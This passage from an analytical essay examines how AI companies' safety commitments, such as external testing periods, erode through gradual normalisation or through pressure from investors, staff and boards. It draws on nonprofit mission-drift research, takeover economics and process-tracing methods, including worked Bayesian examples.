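Drift is also harder to measure in AI than it was at NASA. Engineers could measure O-ring erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with the original expectation of none. Many AI safety practices are too new to have an accepted standard, so current industry practice serves as the standard. If every developer shortens its tests at the same time, no single company looks unusual.

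AI companies employ large safety teams and know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did, which ought to help. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not protect an organisation whose structure still produces drift, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify.

### Who is left to object

Staff turnover can weaken a commitment without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a developer has 100 employees when it makes a promise, doubles in size every year, and loses 10% of the original group each year. After three years, 73 of its 800 employees, or about 9%, were there when it made the promise. The others know the promise only as a document, and they learn what is normal from the current schedule. In the earlier calculation, someone who joined after the fifth release would have seen tests fall from 13.3 days to 5.9, while someone who joined after the ninth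 would have seen them shortened by only one day.

Growth alone weakens a commitment, and changes in who stays and who joins can weaken it further, even if managers drive nobody out. The people who care most about a rule have the most reason to leave when it weakens, and people who dislike the company's pace may never apply.

It is hard to tell how far this has happened at AI companies. Barkett and colleagues name three people who left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders, and report that several departing researchers described standards eroding as one release after another passed without visible harm. These accounts come from people who left unhappy. Barkett and colleagues propose systematically comparing such testimony with the dates of policy changes, but they have not done so. A useful study would also need to include people who stayed and find out whether those who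 replaced the departing staff held different views.

### How the mission changes meaning

The people who stay may also come to understand the mission differently. *Micro Foundations of Mission Drift* (Okafor and Séllei, 2026) offers two psychological explanations of how this happens in hybrid organisations.

One way is through emotion. People feel proud when a funder praises growth and frustrated when a social goal seems out of reach. If this happens regularly, they gradually give more of their attention to commercial work. This effect seems likely to be fairly strong in AI safety. A product launch has a date, an audience and sales figures, but when a safety team prevents an accident, there is usually no event to celebrate.

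The other explanation is that people think less abstractly under constant deadlines. They attend to what is close and concrete, and lose sight of the larger purpose. Okafor and Séllei call the lasting version of this "construal collapse". In their example, a social enterprise sets out to reduce urban homelessness through purposeful employment. After donors press for quarterly figures for years, its staff come to think of the mission as placing 50 clients in jobs every quarter. Similarly, a safety team might start out trying to discover whether a model is dangerous and end up trying to complete the required tests by the deadline.

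Both explanations are plausible, but neither has much evidence yet. Okafor and Séllei built their theory from 23 published studies and did not test it on any organisation. They also allow for a different process, in which people stretch the mission until commercial success counts as serving it. People might reason that making AI safe requires working on the most advanced models, which requires money, which requires popular products, so a successful product contributes to safety. Unlike construal collapse, which makes the mission more concrete, this process makes it more abstract.

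Each step in that chain of reasoning may be true, so people can follow it in good faith. OpenAI's changes to its mission statement followed from a similar argument. But if employees cannot name any profitable product that would harm the mission, the mission no longer helps them decide what to release. This can happen without anyone winning an argument, because someone who objects to a launch now appears to be objecting to the mission itself.

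### When business methods leave the mission intact

None of this means that commercial habits always displace a mission. Meyer (2025), in *Breaking Good?*, reviews three decades of research on nonprofits that adopted business methods. Much of the early work was pessimistic. It warned that contracts, performance targets and fee-paying clients would push nonprofits towards whatever they could sell or measure. Four later surveys found a better picture:

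- Horvath and colleagues (2018) followed 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2005 to 2015. Those with a strategic plan were less likely to become insolvent, but they were also less responsive to their communities' needs.
- Hersberger-Langloh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 521 Swiss nonprofits and found less mission drift among those that managed strategically. Internal management routines made no difference.
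- Suykens and colleagues (2023) surveyed nonprofits in Flanders twice, with 496 responses and then 403. Management tools went with more advocacy and community building as well as more services, and the share of income from sales was unrelated to any of these.
- Terzieva and colleagues (2024) surveyed 593 nonprofits in Vienna and also found that management methods went with more services, advocacy and community building. Organisations that used more of these methods gave members and beneficiaries less say.

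Meyer explains the surprising Swiss result by pointing out that an organisation can be faithful to a mission only if it has stated one clearly, which strategic planning usually makes it do. By the same reasoning, a developer with a precise, written safety policy may drift less than one that relies on shared good intentions. Beaton (2021) did fieldwork with a group of nonprofit leaders, and her findings are compatible with Meyer's. She counts business-style management among the many sources of mission drift but finds that leaders have ways of keeping the mission intact.

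These findings are a good reason not to treat every new sales team or performance target as a sign of erosion, but they are weaker evidence that quiet drift is rare. Most of the data come from executives, as Meyer notes, and an executive whose idea of the mission has shifted along with the organisation will sincerely report no drift. The surveys also mostly record correlations at around the same time, so well-run nonprofits may simply be better at both management and their missions. These nonprofits also had no shareholders, so the findings may not apply to companies with commercial investors.

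Nonprofits in Vienna that used more business methods did more of the work nonprofits are supposed to do, but they gave less say to the people who might object if that work changed. In Switzerland, mission drift was greater among nonprofits that faced more coercive pressure, meaning demands from governments, funders and others they depended on.

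## How do funders and managers force a commitment down against resistance?

Conflict-driven drift requires someone who wants to keep a commitment and someone with the power to overrule them. In the earlier example, a developer promised outside testers eight weeks with every new model. Now a competitor has launched first, and the head of testing insists on the full eight weeks. The written promise supports her, but the people who want a shorter test may control the company's money, computers, staff or board.

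### Where the pressure comes from

| Source of power | How it becomes a demand | What the head of testing can reply |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An investor will join the next funding round only if the model goes on sale this quarter. | Other investors would accept the delay, and an accident would cost this one more than eight weeks of sales. |
| Computing capacity | A supplier will reserve its next data centre for customers that are growing faster. | A rival supplier has capacity, and the current contract guarantees delivery. |
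| Staff | Engineers whose shares depend on the launch threaten to join the competitor. | Other engineers will leave if the company breaks its promise. |
| Board seats | Directors threaten to replace the chief executive unless the launch goes ahead. | Most directors were chosen to protect the mission and will vote to wait. |

Investors can credibly threaten to withhold the next funding round because a young company has few other ways to raise money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that startups rarely earn enough to pay for everything in cash and that banks are reluctant to lend to them. Startups therefore depend on issuing shares, which lets investors bargain over the company's structure as well as its schedule. OpenAI's investors did this by 2024, when they wanted ordinary shares in place of capped returns.

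The risk of an accident deters venture capitalists less than one might expect, because they spread their money over many young companies and hope that one or two will succeed enormously. If an accident destroys one company, they lose what they put in, while a huge success can pay for all their failures. They often sit on the board as well, where they can press for a risky strategy.

A supplier of computing capacity can threaten to cut off an AI developer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. But a supplier that owns part of the developer would wreck its own investment by doing this, so a threat to give the developer lower priority for new data centres is more believable. A developer can protect itself by using more than one supplier. Google and Amazon, which both sell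 computing capacity, have each invested heavily in Anthropic, and either would presumably like to take business from the other.

Managers can often weaken a commitment without threatening anyone, because they set the release date and the testing budget and write most of what the board reads. If the chief executive has already booked a launch event for week three, the head of testing has to ask him to cancel it just to get the company to keep its promise. Her best response is to take the matter to the board before he announces the date.

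### Amoral drift

Some owners care more about money than safety, but a company can also lose a commitment that most of its owners would have voted to keep. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, call this amoral drift and show how a takeover can cause it.

In their model, a company can operate in a clean way or a dirty way. In one example, the clean company makes a $100 profit and harms nobody, while the dirty one makes $150 and does $60 of damage to people outside it. Shareholders give the damage a weight between 0 (they don't care) and 1 (they count it like a loss of their own), but only if they feel responsible for it. Going clean costs $50 and prevents $60 of damage, so a shareholder votes for it if her weight is above 50/60, or five sixths.

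Suppose a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the company, which is worth $100 while it stays clean. The bidder announces that once it controls the company, it will buy out at $110 everyone who refused. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed does better by selling at $120 than by waiting for $110. One who expects it to fail also does better by selling, because she can buy her shares back at the old price. If everyone reasons like this, the bidder gets the company and makes it dirty.

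Conscience could stop this only if shareholders thought their own choice mattered. A shareholder accepts the harmful bid if

personal gain > weight on the harm × harm × chance that her decision settles the outcome.

Suppose she gains $200 by selling, the takeover will do $10 million of harm, and she gives that harm a weight of 0.5.

| Chance that her decision settles the outcome | Harm as she counts it | Her gain | What she does |
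|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $5 | $200 | Sells |
| One in 25,000 | $200 | $200 | Could go either way |
| Certain | $5 million | $200 | Refuses |

Her values are the same in every row. If 20,000 shareholders are in her position, they gain $4 million between them and cause $10 million of harm, though each of them would have refused if the decision had been hers alone. (With more than 50,000 of them, the gains would exceed the harm, and the sale would no longer be a net loss to society.)

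Refusing to sell costs her $200 even if it changes nothing. A vote on the bid would go differently, because voting against it would cost her money only if hers were the deciding vote, so she could vote as if it were.

A rich and conscientious buyer would not reverse the change either. In the earlier example, the buyer would have to pay $150 for the dirty company and would own one worth $100 after cleaning it up. So takeovers push companies only toward becoming dirtier.

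### How far the model applies to AI companies

The result depends on how much of the harm people feel responsible for. In the example above, the shareholder considers all $10 million of harm, but Hart and Zingales assume that she feels responsible only for her share. With 20,000 equal shareholders, that is $500 each, which she counts at half, or $250. She would still narrowly refuse if the decision were hers alone.

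For a catastrophe, the two assumptions lead to opposite predictions. If the harm rises to $10 billion and the chance stays at one in a million, a shareholder who counts all the harm weighs $5,000 against her $200 and refuses, while one who counts only her share weighs 25 cents and sells. Hart and Zingales count only a share so that moral concern does not outweigh money for every small investor, which seems reasonable for pollution. They also assume that the harm falls on other people. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, including her, may not reason this way.

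Bond and Levit (2026), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, raise a different objection. In their model, shareholders who refuse to sell keep their shares, so each is tempted to hold on if the takeover will make the company more profitable. They find that this temptation offsets the shareholder's excuse that her choice makes no difference. Hart and Zingales get their result partly because their bidder can force holdouts to accept a lower price.

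Bond and Levit also find that investors' moral concerns can help a harmful bid succeed. Some investors mainly dislike owning a harmful company and care less about what it does after they sell, so they want to sell if they expect the bid to succeed. Bond and Levit think this may explain why the tobacco company Philip Morris International was able to buy Vectura, a British maker of inhaled medicines for lung disease, for £1.1 billion in 2021. Thirty-five health organisations warned against the sale, but holders of 75% of the shares approved it, including funds whose rules nominally excluded tobacco. The offer was also well above the market price, so discomfort may not have been the main reason. The mechanism is still worrying for a safety commitment, because investors who sell to avoid owning a harmful company leave it to people who mind less.

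Hostile takeovers are no longer the main danger in the United States. Hart and Zingales say that Delaware law now makes it very hard to force out holdout shareholders at a much lower price, and that takeover defences usually require a bidder to win a vote. A bidder would also struggle to take over OpenAI, which its foundation controls, or Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors.

Hart and Zingales think some drift remains because directors wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. They cite Martin Shkreli, who ran the drug company Turing when it raised the price of a medicine called Daraprim fifty-fold. He said Delaware law required him to do everything he could for his shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales reply that he could have refused without fear of a lawsuit, on the grounds that the increase would ruin the company's reputation. If directors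 tell the head of testing that they have a legal duty to launch, she can ask which law requires it, a question they would find especially hard to answer at a public benefit corporation.

### Superstakeholders

Most proposals for preventing amoral drift take power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited shareholders' power in this way but left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders", who have the same interest in profit. A superstakeholder is an employee, supplier or partner who provides something the company cannot do without and has a large stake in its future profits.

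Employees on salaries and suppliers paid in cash have reason to be cautious. An employee gains little if a risky strategy succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, and a supplier wants a customer that will still exist next year. Shares reduce this caution by giving both a large part of the gains. Those gains can be large. When OpenAI's employees sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

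These people can also do much more damage than a shareholder who sells. The chapter suggests, in what it calls speculation, that OpenAI's staff and Microsoft used this power in November 2023 to bring back Altman after the board dismissed him.

The argument is convincing about why insulating a board from shareholders may not be enough, but less convincing about whether staff will push for speed or for safety. An engineer who is hard to replace can threaten to leave over a broken safety promise just as easily as over a delayed launch. Some people have acted on such concerns. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and said at the time that they were committed to safety. Owning shares doesn't always give staff a reason to hurry either, since someone who cannot sell for four years has a reason to worry about an accident in year three. And when employees threaten to resign over who runs their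 company, observers can't tell from the threat alone whether they are protecting their shares, their jobs or a leader they trust.

Hart and Zingales's reasoning helps explain why staff who want to defend a mission have a harder problem. Suppose an engineer would give up $1 million in shares by resigning in protest, and the harm and the weight she gives it are the same as before. Resigning makes sense only if it has more than a 20% chance of changing the decision. One engineer rarely has that much influence, but 500 threatening to resign together might, and if the company gives in, none of them has to give up their shares.

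The side that wants to launch will often have the advantage because it can organise more easily. Shareholders can all see how a delay affects the value of their shares, whereas people who care about safety may disagree about whether six weeks of testing would have been enough. People who care about safety also tend to leave one at a time, which harms the company less than leaving together would and makes the next protest smaller.

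But if the harm is $10 billion, the engineer needs only a one in 5,000 chance of changing the decision to justify resisting. An AI company that recruits people who believe in catastrophic risk may therefore have staff unusually willing to resist, at least while they still believe in it.

### Boards that split into factions

The head of testing may hope the board will decide in her favour. An organisation with two purposes has good reason to appoint directors who understand each one, but those directors may not work well together.

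Anne-Claire Pache, Julie Battilana and Channing Spencer studied boards at work integration social enterprises, businesses that employ people who have trouble finding jobs. They found in *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals* (2018) that mixed boards were more prone to governance crises, which distracted directors from both their social and commercial purposes. Battilana and Pache, writing with Chloe Lemmel-Hay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, report that boards often split into a social faction and a commercial one when members feel at odds and don't share the same values.

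Similar divisions can arise wherever directors represent different groups. In *A Tale of Two Factions*, Veltrop, Hermes and colleagues (2015) studied 318 Dutch pension fund boards, whose members often represent particular interests. They argue that a board is likely to perform worse when its factions also differ demographically, because members start to see each other as "us" and "them". *When Stakeholder Representation Leads to Faultlines* makes a related point about social enterprises whose directors each represent a different group of stakeholders.

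A deadlocked board probably helps whoever runs the company from day to day. If the directors cannot agree whether to enforce the eight weeks, the chief executive's launch date stands unless the existing rules require the board's consent.

Boards can also avoid a split. Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2019), in *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises*, describe boards that kept both purposes in view by giving one side a stable majority and making sure the majority considered the minority's opinions. At IDEES, a French social enterprise in temporary work, the chair met directors individually between meetings and explained each group's views to the other, and the board had regular dinners.

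These methods address misunderstandings, so they may help an AI company's board less. The two sides there can understand each other and still want different things because billions of dollars depend on the decision.

### Winning by replacing the opposition

Managers can also end a dispute by changing who works there. *Logic Salience in Ideologically-torn Nonprofit Hybrids* (Jönsson, 2019) describes this at Skyddsvärnet, a Swedish charity founded in 1910 to help offenders and prevent crime. It lost its public funding in the 1990s and began selling services such as supported housing to government bodies, competing with private companies. By 2015 it had about 80 regular employees and was expanding quickly.

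Jönsson observed one management meeting that August, then interviewed 13 people: the six managers, two former employees, four board members and a former director. The meeting ran smoothly until someone mentioned "professionalisation". The conversation stopped, then moved to another subject. In the interviews, almost everyone agreed that the charity needed both its mission and its income, but they disagreed about how fast it should grow and what it might lose as it grew.

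Jönsson sorted them into three groups by their views. One group leaned towards the market and supported the expansion, another leaned towards the mission and thought the charity was becoming too much like a company, and the third was somewhere between. The director described "a continuous internal battle" over money, while the personnel manager blamed the tension on people's ideals.

The managers who favoured growth also did the hiring. The director said she had deliberately recruited managers from outside the nonprofit world. Meanwhile, many employees left, some because they disliked the new emphasis on income. Jönsson concludes that expansion and hiring reduced the tension and made the market outlook dominant, although people still said both outlooks mattered equally.

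This is strong evidence that an organisation can claim to balance two purposes while one is taking priority, but weaker evidence that Skyddsvärnet drifted from its mission. Jönsson did not measure whether clients received worse help, and the director had a fair point that a bankrupt charity helps nobody. The study covers one organisation, and most interviewees were managers or board members. Jönsson's doctoral thesis, *Logic Salience* (2022), extends the work to other nonprofits in Sweden and South Africa and reports a similar pattern, in which people say they support both purposes but act on the one they identify with most.

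### Giving way in advance

Bond and Levit point out that the possibility of a takeover bid influences managers whether or not anyone makes one. In Hart and Zingales's model, for example, the board of a clean company may turn it dirty just to make it less attractive to a bidder who has not yet appeared.

Similarly, according to its director, the charity Skyddsvärnet bought and furnished a large house because the Swedish prison service said it wanted housing for women offenders. The prison service never sent anyone to live there. The charity became more reluctant to start projects that might lose money, without the prison service having to ask.

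Directors of an AI company can make the same calculation about a safety commitment. Suppose the board assigns 100 points to keeping the eight-week test and would lose 20 points by fighting investors, whether or not it won. Fighting makes sense only if the board has more than a 20% chance of winning. If the directors put their chances at 10%, they will shorten the test themselves, perhaps months before the next funding round. They might record the decision in the minutes as a change to the release schedule.

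The directors in this example still want a longer test than the investors do, and they might restore the eight-week test if the investors became weaker. This differs from gradual drift, in which people have come to think of the shorter test as normal. It also differs from conflict-driven drift, which requires a sustained dispute, because the directors gave up before one could start.

Open fights are therefore a poor guide to where the pressure is greatest. People fight when they think they might win, so safety staff who argue with management every month may still have some power. At a company where they have none, the same conflict of interests may exist without any visible dispute.

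## What evidence would tell the two patterns apart?

An outsider usually starts with two versions of a policy. In the earlier example, the old version gave outside testers eight weeks with every new model, and the current version gives them one week. Comparing the texts shows how much the commitment weakened, but not whether people let the testing period shrink one release at a time or the head of testing fought to keep the eight weeks and lost. Finding out requires other evidence, and it helps to write down beforehand what evidence each pattern should have left.

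The predictions below follow from how the two patterns work. They don't come from a count of past cases.

| What to look at | If the drift was gradual | If conflict drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Size and spacing of policy edits | Many small edits over several releases, usually after practice has already changed | One or two large edits after a long period without any |
| Timing against funding rounds | No closer to funding rounds than chance would put them | Shortly before a round closes, or as a condition of it |
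| Recorded objections | Few, scattered and mostly about details | Repeated objections to the loss of the commitment itself, with replies from management |
| Votes | None, or routine approval | A split vote, abstentions, or new directors just before the vote |
| Departures and stated reasons | Ordinary turnover, for mixed reasons | Defenders of the commitment leave around the time of the decision and cite it |
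| Budgets and computing time for safety work | A slowly falling share, even if the total grows | A sudden cut, or a refusal to hand over what the company promised |
| Length of testing | A little shorter with each model | Much shorter from one model to the next, on a manager's orders |
| Who drafted the change | The staff who maintain the policy | Executives, lawyers or investors' representatives, without the people who run the tests |

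The rows on edits, budgets and testing mostly measure how fast the commitments changed, while the rows on objections, votes, departures and drafting show whether anyone opposed the changes. People can also oppose slow change, so the evidence about opposition deserves more weight.

A split board vote is good evidence of conflict, but a unanimous vote doesn't rule it out, because a board can settle a bitter dispute in private before voting.

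A single recorded objection proves little either. Barkett and colleagues note that in all three historical disasters they examine, people inside had raised concerns through the proper channels and managers had overruled them. Managers at the American aviation regulator, for example, overruled their engineers' concerns about certifying the Boeing 737 MAX. Since even the standard examples of normalisation contain objections, a sustained argument about the same commitment is better evidence of conflict-driven drift.

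Budgets can also mislead in the other direction, because a safety team's share can fall while its resources grow. Suppose a developer's total computing power triples every year while its safety team's allocation doubles. A team that starts with 20% of the total has about 9% after two years, but it can run four times as many experiments. If the company had promised the team 20%, it would have broken that promise without taking computing power away from anyone.

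The wording of the edits helps show whether the company was learning or lowering its standards. If a company is normalising risk, Barkett and colleagues expect it to make its procedures more permissive and to entrench clauses that let it relax a rule when competitors do. If it is learning, they expect it to qualify or strengthen the thresholds at which its safeguards apply. This helps test a company's claim that a revision was justified, but it doesn't distinguish gradual from conflict-driven drift, because both would produce permissive wording.

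### Process tracing and its four tests

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single case by checking whether each step in a proposed causal chain left the evidence we would expect. It suits events that happen once, such as a war, a tax reform or the end of a company's promise.

David Collier stresses in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) that the method begins with careful description. One of his examples is Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. She argued that horror at the first bombs had grown into a taboo. Before she could test this explanation, she had to establish that the horror was real and how far it had spread.

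To describe how a safety commitment changed, a researcher needs a dated series of snapshots. Each should record the policy in force, how long the latest test lasted and who could approve a change. Without these, the researcher may try to explain a sudden cut that was really the last of ten small ones.

Collier then sorts evidence into four tests, which differ in whether failing rules an explanation out and whether passing confirms it. The examples here all test the claim that conflict drove the change.

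| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | The company shortened the test within two months of a funding round. |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | Someone with a say over testing opposed the change before it took effect. |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | After months of argument, a manager overruled the head of testing by email and cited an investor's demand. |
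| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rival explanations ruled out | Ruled out | A complete file of drafts, comments and minutes shows a long dispute that management won. |

A claim of conflict is unlikely to pass the hoop test without a real dispute, because a conflict requires opponents. Passing the test proves little, since a company with thousands of employees will nearly always include someone who disliked the change. A smoking-gun email would be strong evidence for the claim, but its absence weakens the claim only slightly, because a manager who expects journalists or a court to read his email may telephone instead.

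The hoop test for gradual drift is whether the eight-week testing period shrank in steps. If the last test under the old policy ran for the full eight weeks and the next ran for one week, that rules out gradual drift, even if nobody objected.

Collier warns against applying the four labels rigidly, because the same evidence can serve as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. A researcher who has spoken in confidence to everyone on the testing team and found no opponent can fairly rule out a dispute. If she has only press coverage, the lack of an opponent is a straw in the wind, meaning it only weakly suggests that there was no dispute.

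The doubly decisive test is mostly an ideal, because outsiders seldom get a complete file, and even a complete file may support both explanations. For example, the testers might have lost their first four weeks without complaint and then fought over the rest. In a note he added in 2019, Collier accepts that rival explanations do not always exclude each other.

### An invented example with numbers

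Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think the four labels are unnecessary, because evidence always favours one explanation over another to some degree. They would have the researcher imagine a world in which one explanation is true, ask how probable the evidence would be there, and then do the same for the rival explanation. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other.

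Suppose an investigator finds no record of anyone objecting to the shortened test, and learns that an investment agreement signed that year required the change. Before seeing this evidence, she thought gradual and conflict-driven drift were equally likely.

| Evidence | Probability under gradual drift | Probability under conflict | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded objection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
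| A funding term required the change | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the prior odds by each ratio:

odds of gradual drift to conflict = 1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.4) × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = 0.4

Odds of 0.4 to 1 give gradual drift a probability of 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29%, and conflict 71%. The silence alone would have put gradual drift at 67%, but the funding term outweighs the silence because it is five times as likely under conflict. The term is still possible under gradual drift, since an investor's lawyers may write into a contract what the company was already doing.

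The evidence behind the 71% is weak by Fairfield and Charman's standard. They measure evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, as decisive. On this scale the silence counts 3 decibels towards gradual drift and the funding term counts 7 towards conflict, leaving a net 4 towards conflict. They find that even a published example of "smoking gun" evidence, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 under its two competing hypotheses, reaches only 6 decibels.

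The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who initially thought gradual drift three times as likely as conflict would end at 55% for gradual drift, while someone who initially thought conflict three times as likely would end at 12%. As one remedy, Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting only the combined ratio, here 0.4, and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

### When objections are usually hidden

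Finding no recorded objections is stronger evidence of gradual drift when more objections leave a record. Suppose somebody always objects under conflict-driven drift, but only one time in three under gradual drift. If 60% of objections leave a record, the chance of finding none is 0.4 under conflict-driven drift and 0.8 under gradual drift, as in the example. The table varies only the percentage of objections that leave a record.

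| Chance that an objection leaves a record | No record under gradual drift | No record under conflict | Likelihood ratio of the silence | Gradual drift, after both pieces of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.0 | 58% |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 29% |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.3 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 17% |

If an investigator had only a 10% chance of finding signs of a conflict that took place, finding none would be almost no evidence against one, and the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the funding term. If the chance were 90%, finding none would be strong enough evidence to make gradual drift the more likely explanation. An investigator who can read the company's internal messages should therefore draw a different conclusion from finding nothing than one who relies on newspapers.

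Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that, within each pattern, learning about the funding term does not change how likely the silence is. That could easily be wrong. Staff who knew a signed contract had settled the matter might not have bothered to write anything down. If this raises the chance of silence under conflict from 0.4 to 0.7, the probability of gradual drift falls to 19%. The contract might instead have forced managers to explain the change in writing, which would have invited written replies. If this lowers the chance of silence under conflict to 0.2, the probability of gradual drift rises to 44%.

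The correct procedure is to judge each piece of evidence in light of those already counted. Fairfield and Charman admit that this can be extremely hard with qualitative evidence.

The example also leaves out every other explanation. Fairfield and Charman insist on naming the rival explanations, because "not gradual drift" could mean too many things to have a probability. They illustrate this with a suspect's glove at a murder scene, which is fairly likely to be there if a bitter ex-spouse was the killer and framed the suspect, but unlikely if the killer was a stranger.

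Suppose the investigator adds justified revision as a third possibility and considers all three equally likely at the start. She gives justified revision a 0.7 chance of leaving no recorded objection and a 0.1 chance of appearing as a funding term.

| Explanation | Chance of both pieces of evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 23% |
| Conflict-driven drift | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 57% |
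| Justified revision | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 20% |

The odds between gradual and conflict-driven drift have not changed, but the probability of conflict-driven drift has dropped from 71% to 57%. Adding other explanations, such as a board that gave way before anyone asked it to, would lower that probability further. The investigator could also add explanations for mixed cases, such as "mostly gradual, with a fight at the end".

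All these probabilities are invented, and Fairfield and Charman concede that numbers for real cases would also be somewhat arbitrary. Their better argument for using numbers is that they help people find where they disagree. Two people who dispute the 71% might discover that they agree about everything except how often investors put such terms in writing, which they could investigate by reading some investment agreements.

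### Why the record misleads

Lawsuits make conflict look more common than it is. A court can force a company to hand over emails about a dispute, but a gradual change gives nobody an obvious reason to sue. Suppose that out of 100 eroded commitments, 80 weakened gradually and 20 after a fight. If lawsuits and leaks expose half of the fights and 5% of the gradual changes, the public will know about ten fights and four gradual changes, and conflict will seem to explain 71% of cases instead of 20%.

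Confidentiality agreements make conflict harder to detect, because they keep people who objected from talking about it. Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, advise researchers to ask whether the people involved had reasons to leave no trace, and whether those reasons fit the theory. In a conflict they often do, since the winners would rather not publicize the fight and the losers may have signed agreements not to discuss it. In gradual drift, people think the change is normal and have little to hide, so test schedules and old drafts should survive. If those are missing, gradual drift becomes somewhat less plausible.

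Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte also suggest gathering evidence from outside the case about how people behave. A researcher could run an anonymous survey asking employees at several developers whether they would put an objection to a safety decision in writing. The answers would give a rough figure for the first column of the table on hidden objections, which is otherwise guesswork.

However, researchers can use the possibility of hidden evidence to excuse a failed prediction. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, written for people who evaluate British higher education, repeats an example from the methods literature in which someone feels in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that there is none, because the person would notice a coin. If a researcher predicts a dispute, finds no trace of one and then blames confidentiality agreements, she has altered her theory to explain the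 missing evidence. TASO recommends deriving a new prediction from the altered theory and testing it. For instance, she might predict that former employees will describe the dispute once the company releases them from their agreements. If the company releases them and they still describe no dispute, she should give up the theory.

When someone makes a claim, Fairfield and Charman treat the evidence as the fact that the person said it, not as the claim itself. Under all three explanations, a chief executive would probably say that a policy changed because the company had learned something, so the statement hardly favours any of them. The same executive's admission that investors had insisted on the change would be much stronger evidence, because it is embarrassing and he would have little reason to invent it.

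Barkett and colleagues would treat agreement between independent accounts as support for normalisation, but it would be hard to establish that the accounts are independent. If several former employees tell the same story after reading one another's accounts, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

A company may show no open conflict over a safety commitment only because the dissenters have left. A researcher can check for this by listing everyone who had a say over the commitment when the company made it and tracking down those who have since left.

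James Mahoney separates three things that process tracing can help establish: that a first event happened, that a later one happened, and that the first caused the second. The dates of a funding round and a policy edit establish only the first two, though they are probably the most tempting evidence because they are public.

Suppose a developer raises money every six months and an analyst counts any edit within two months before or after a round as suspicious. That window covers four of every six months, so two thirds of edits would fall inside it by chance. Even if conflict-driven edits always fell inside it, one match would favor conflict by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Five matches in a row would raise the ratio to about 7.6, but only if they are independent, and a company may well schedule its releases, edits and fundraising together. A rival's launch could also prompt both the edit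 and the need for money.

The content of a policy change can reveal more about its cause than its date does. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, proposes using the detailed features of an outcome as evidence of what caused it. Suppose an investment agreement defines a "major model" in an unusual way, and the revised safety policy contains the same definition. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. If instead the new policy allows one week for testing, and the last three tests took six, seven and eight days, the text probably describes what the staff were already doing. Wang's approach needs extra assumptions, in this case that the policy's writers had no other source for the wording. For example, a law firm that worked on both documents could have used its own standard definition.

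### Real hybrids and borrowed language

Both patterns assume that the company once meant its promise. If it talked about safety only to attract employees or reassure regulators, it never had much commitment for pressure to erode.

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) offers a test by distinguishing hybrid logics from hijacked ones. In a hybrid logic, two ways of reasoning both guide the organisation's decisions, while in a hijacked logic, people speak the language of one but decide by the other. A developer shows a hybrid logic when it delays a profitable model because its testers are worried, and a hijacked logic when its executives talk about safety but release every model on the date the sales team chose.

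Sarkar and Faik first set aside decisions in which the weaker logic could not have mattered. Sometimes a law or standard procedure excludes it. For example, a company may be unable to consult the public about a model's dangers if doing so would reveal information critical to national security. In other cases the logic makes no sense for the decision, as with a public consultation on low-level numerical settings for training. In either case, an analyst cannot judge the company's sincerity from the lack of public consultation.

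For the remaining decisions they look at three indicators, which can be put as questions about a safety commitment:

- **Durability:** Does the concern for safety persist over a long period, or does it appear only when the company needs it, such as before a hearing?
- **Integration:** Does it affect how the company evaluates models, holds people accountable and governs itself, or only a few isolated decisions?
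- **Conflict resolution:** When safety and revenue collide, does the company have a working way to settle the matter, with clear roles and responsibilities?

A dispute is evidence of conflict-driven drift only if it weakens a safety commitment. A company in which safety staff regularly object, managers answer them and a neutral party decides may be a healthy hybrid.

The test is not yet reliable. The idea of hijacking comes from *Logics in Action* (McPherson and Sauder, 2013), a study based on 15 months of observation in an American drug court. It found that professionals there borrowed one another's ways of arguing, such as appeals to punishment or rehabilitation, to negotiate decisions in particular cases. Judging a whole company's sincerity from its documents is very different from watching people argue in a courtroom. Sarkar and Faik accept that intentions are hard to infer from what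 an organisation does.

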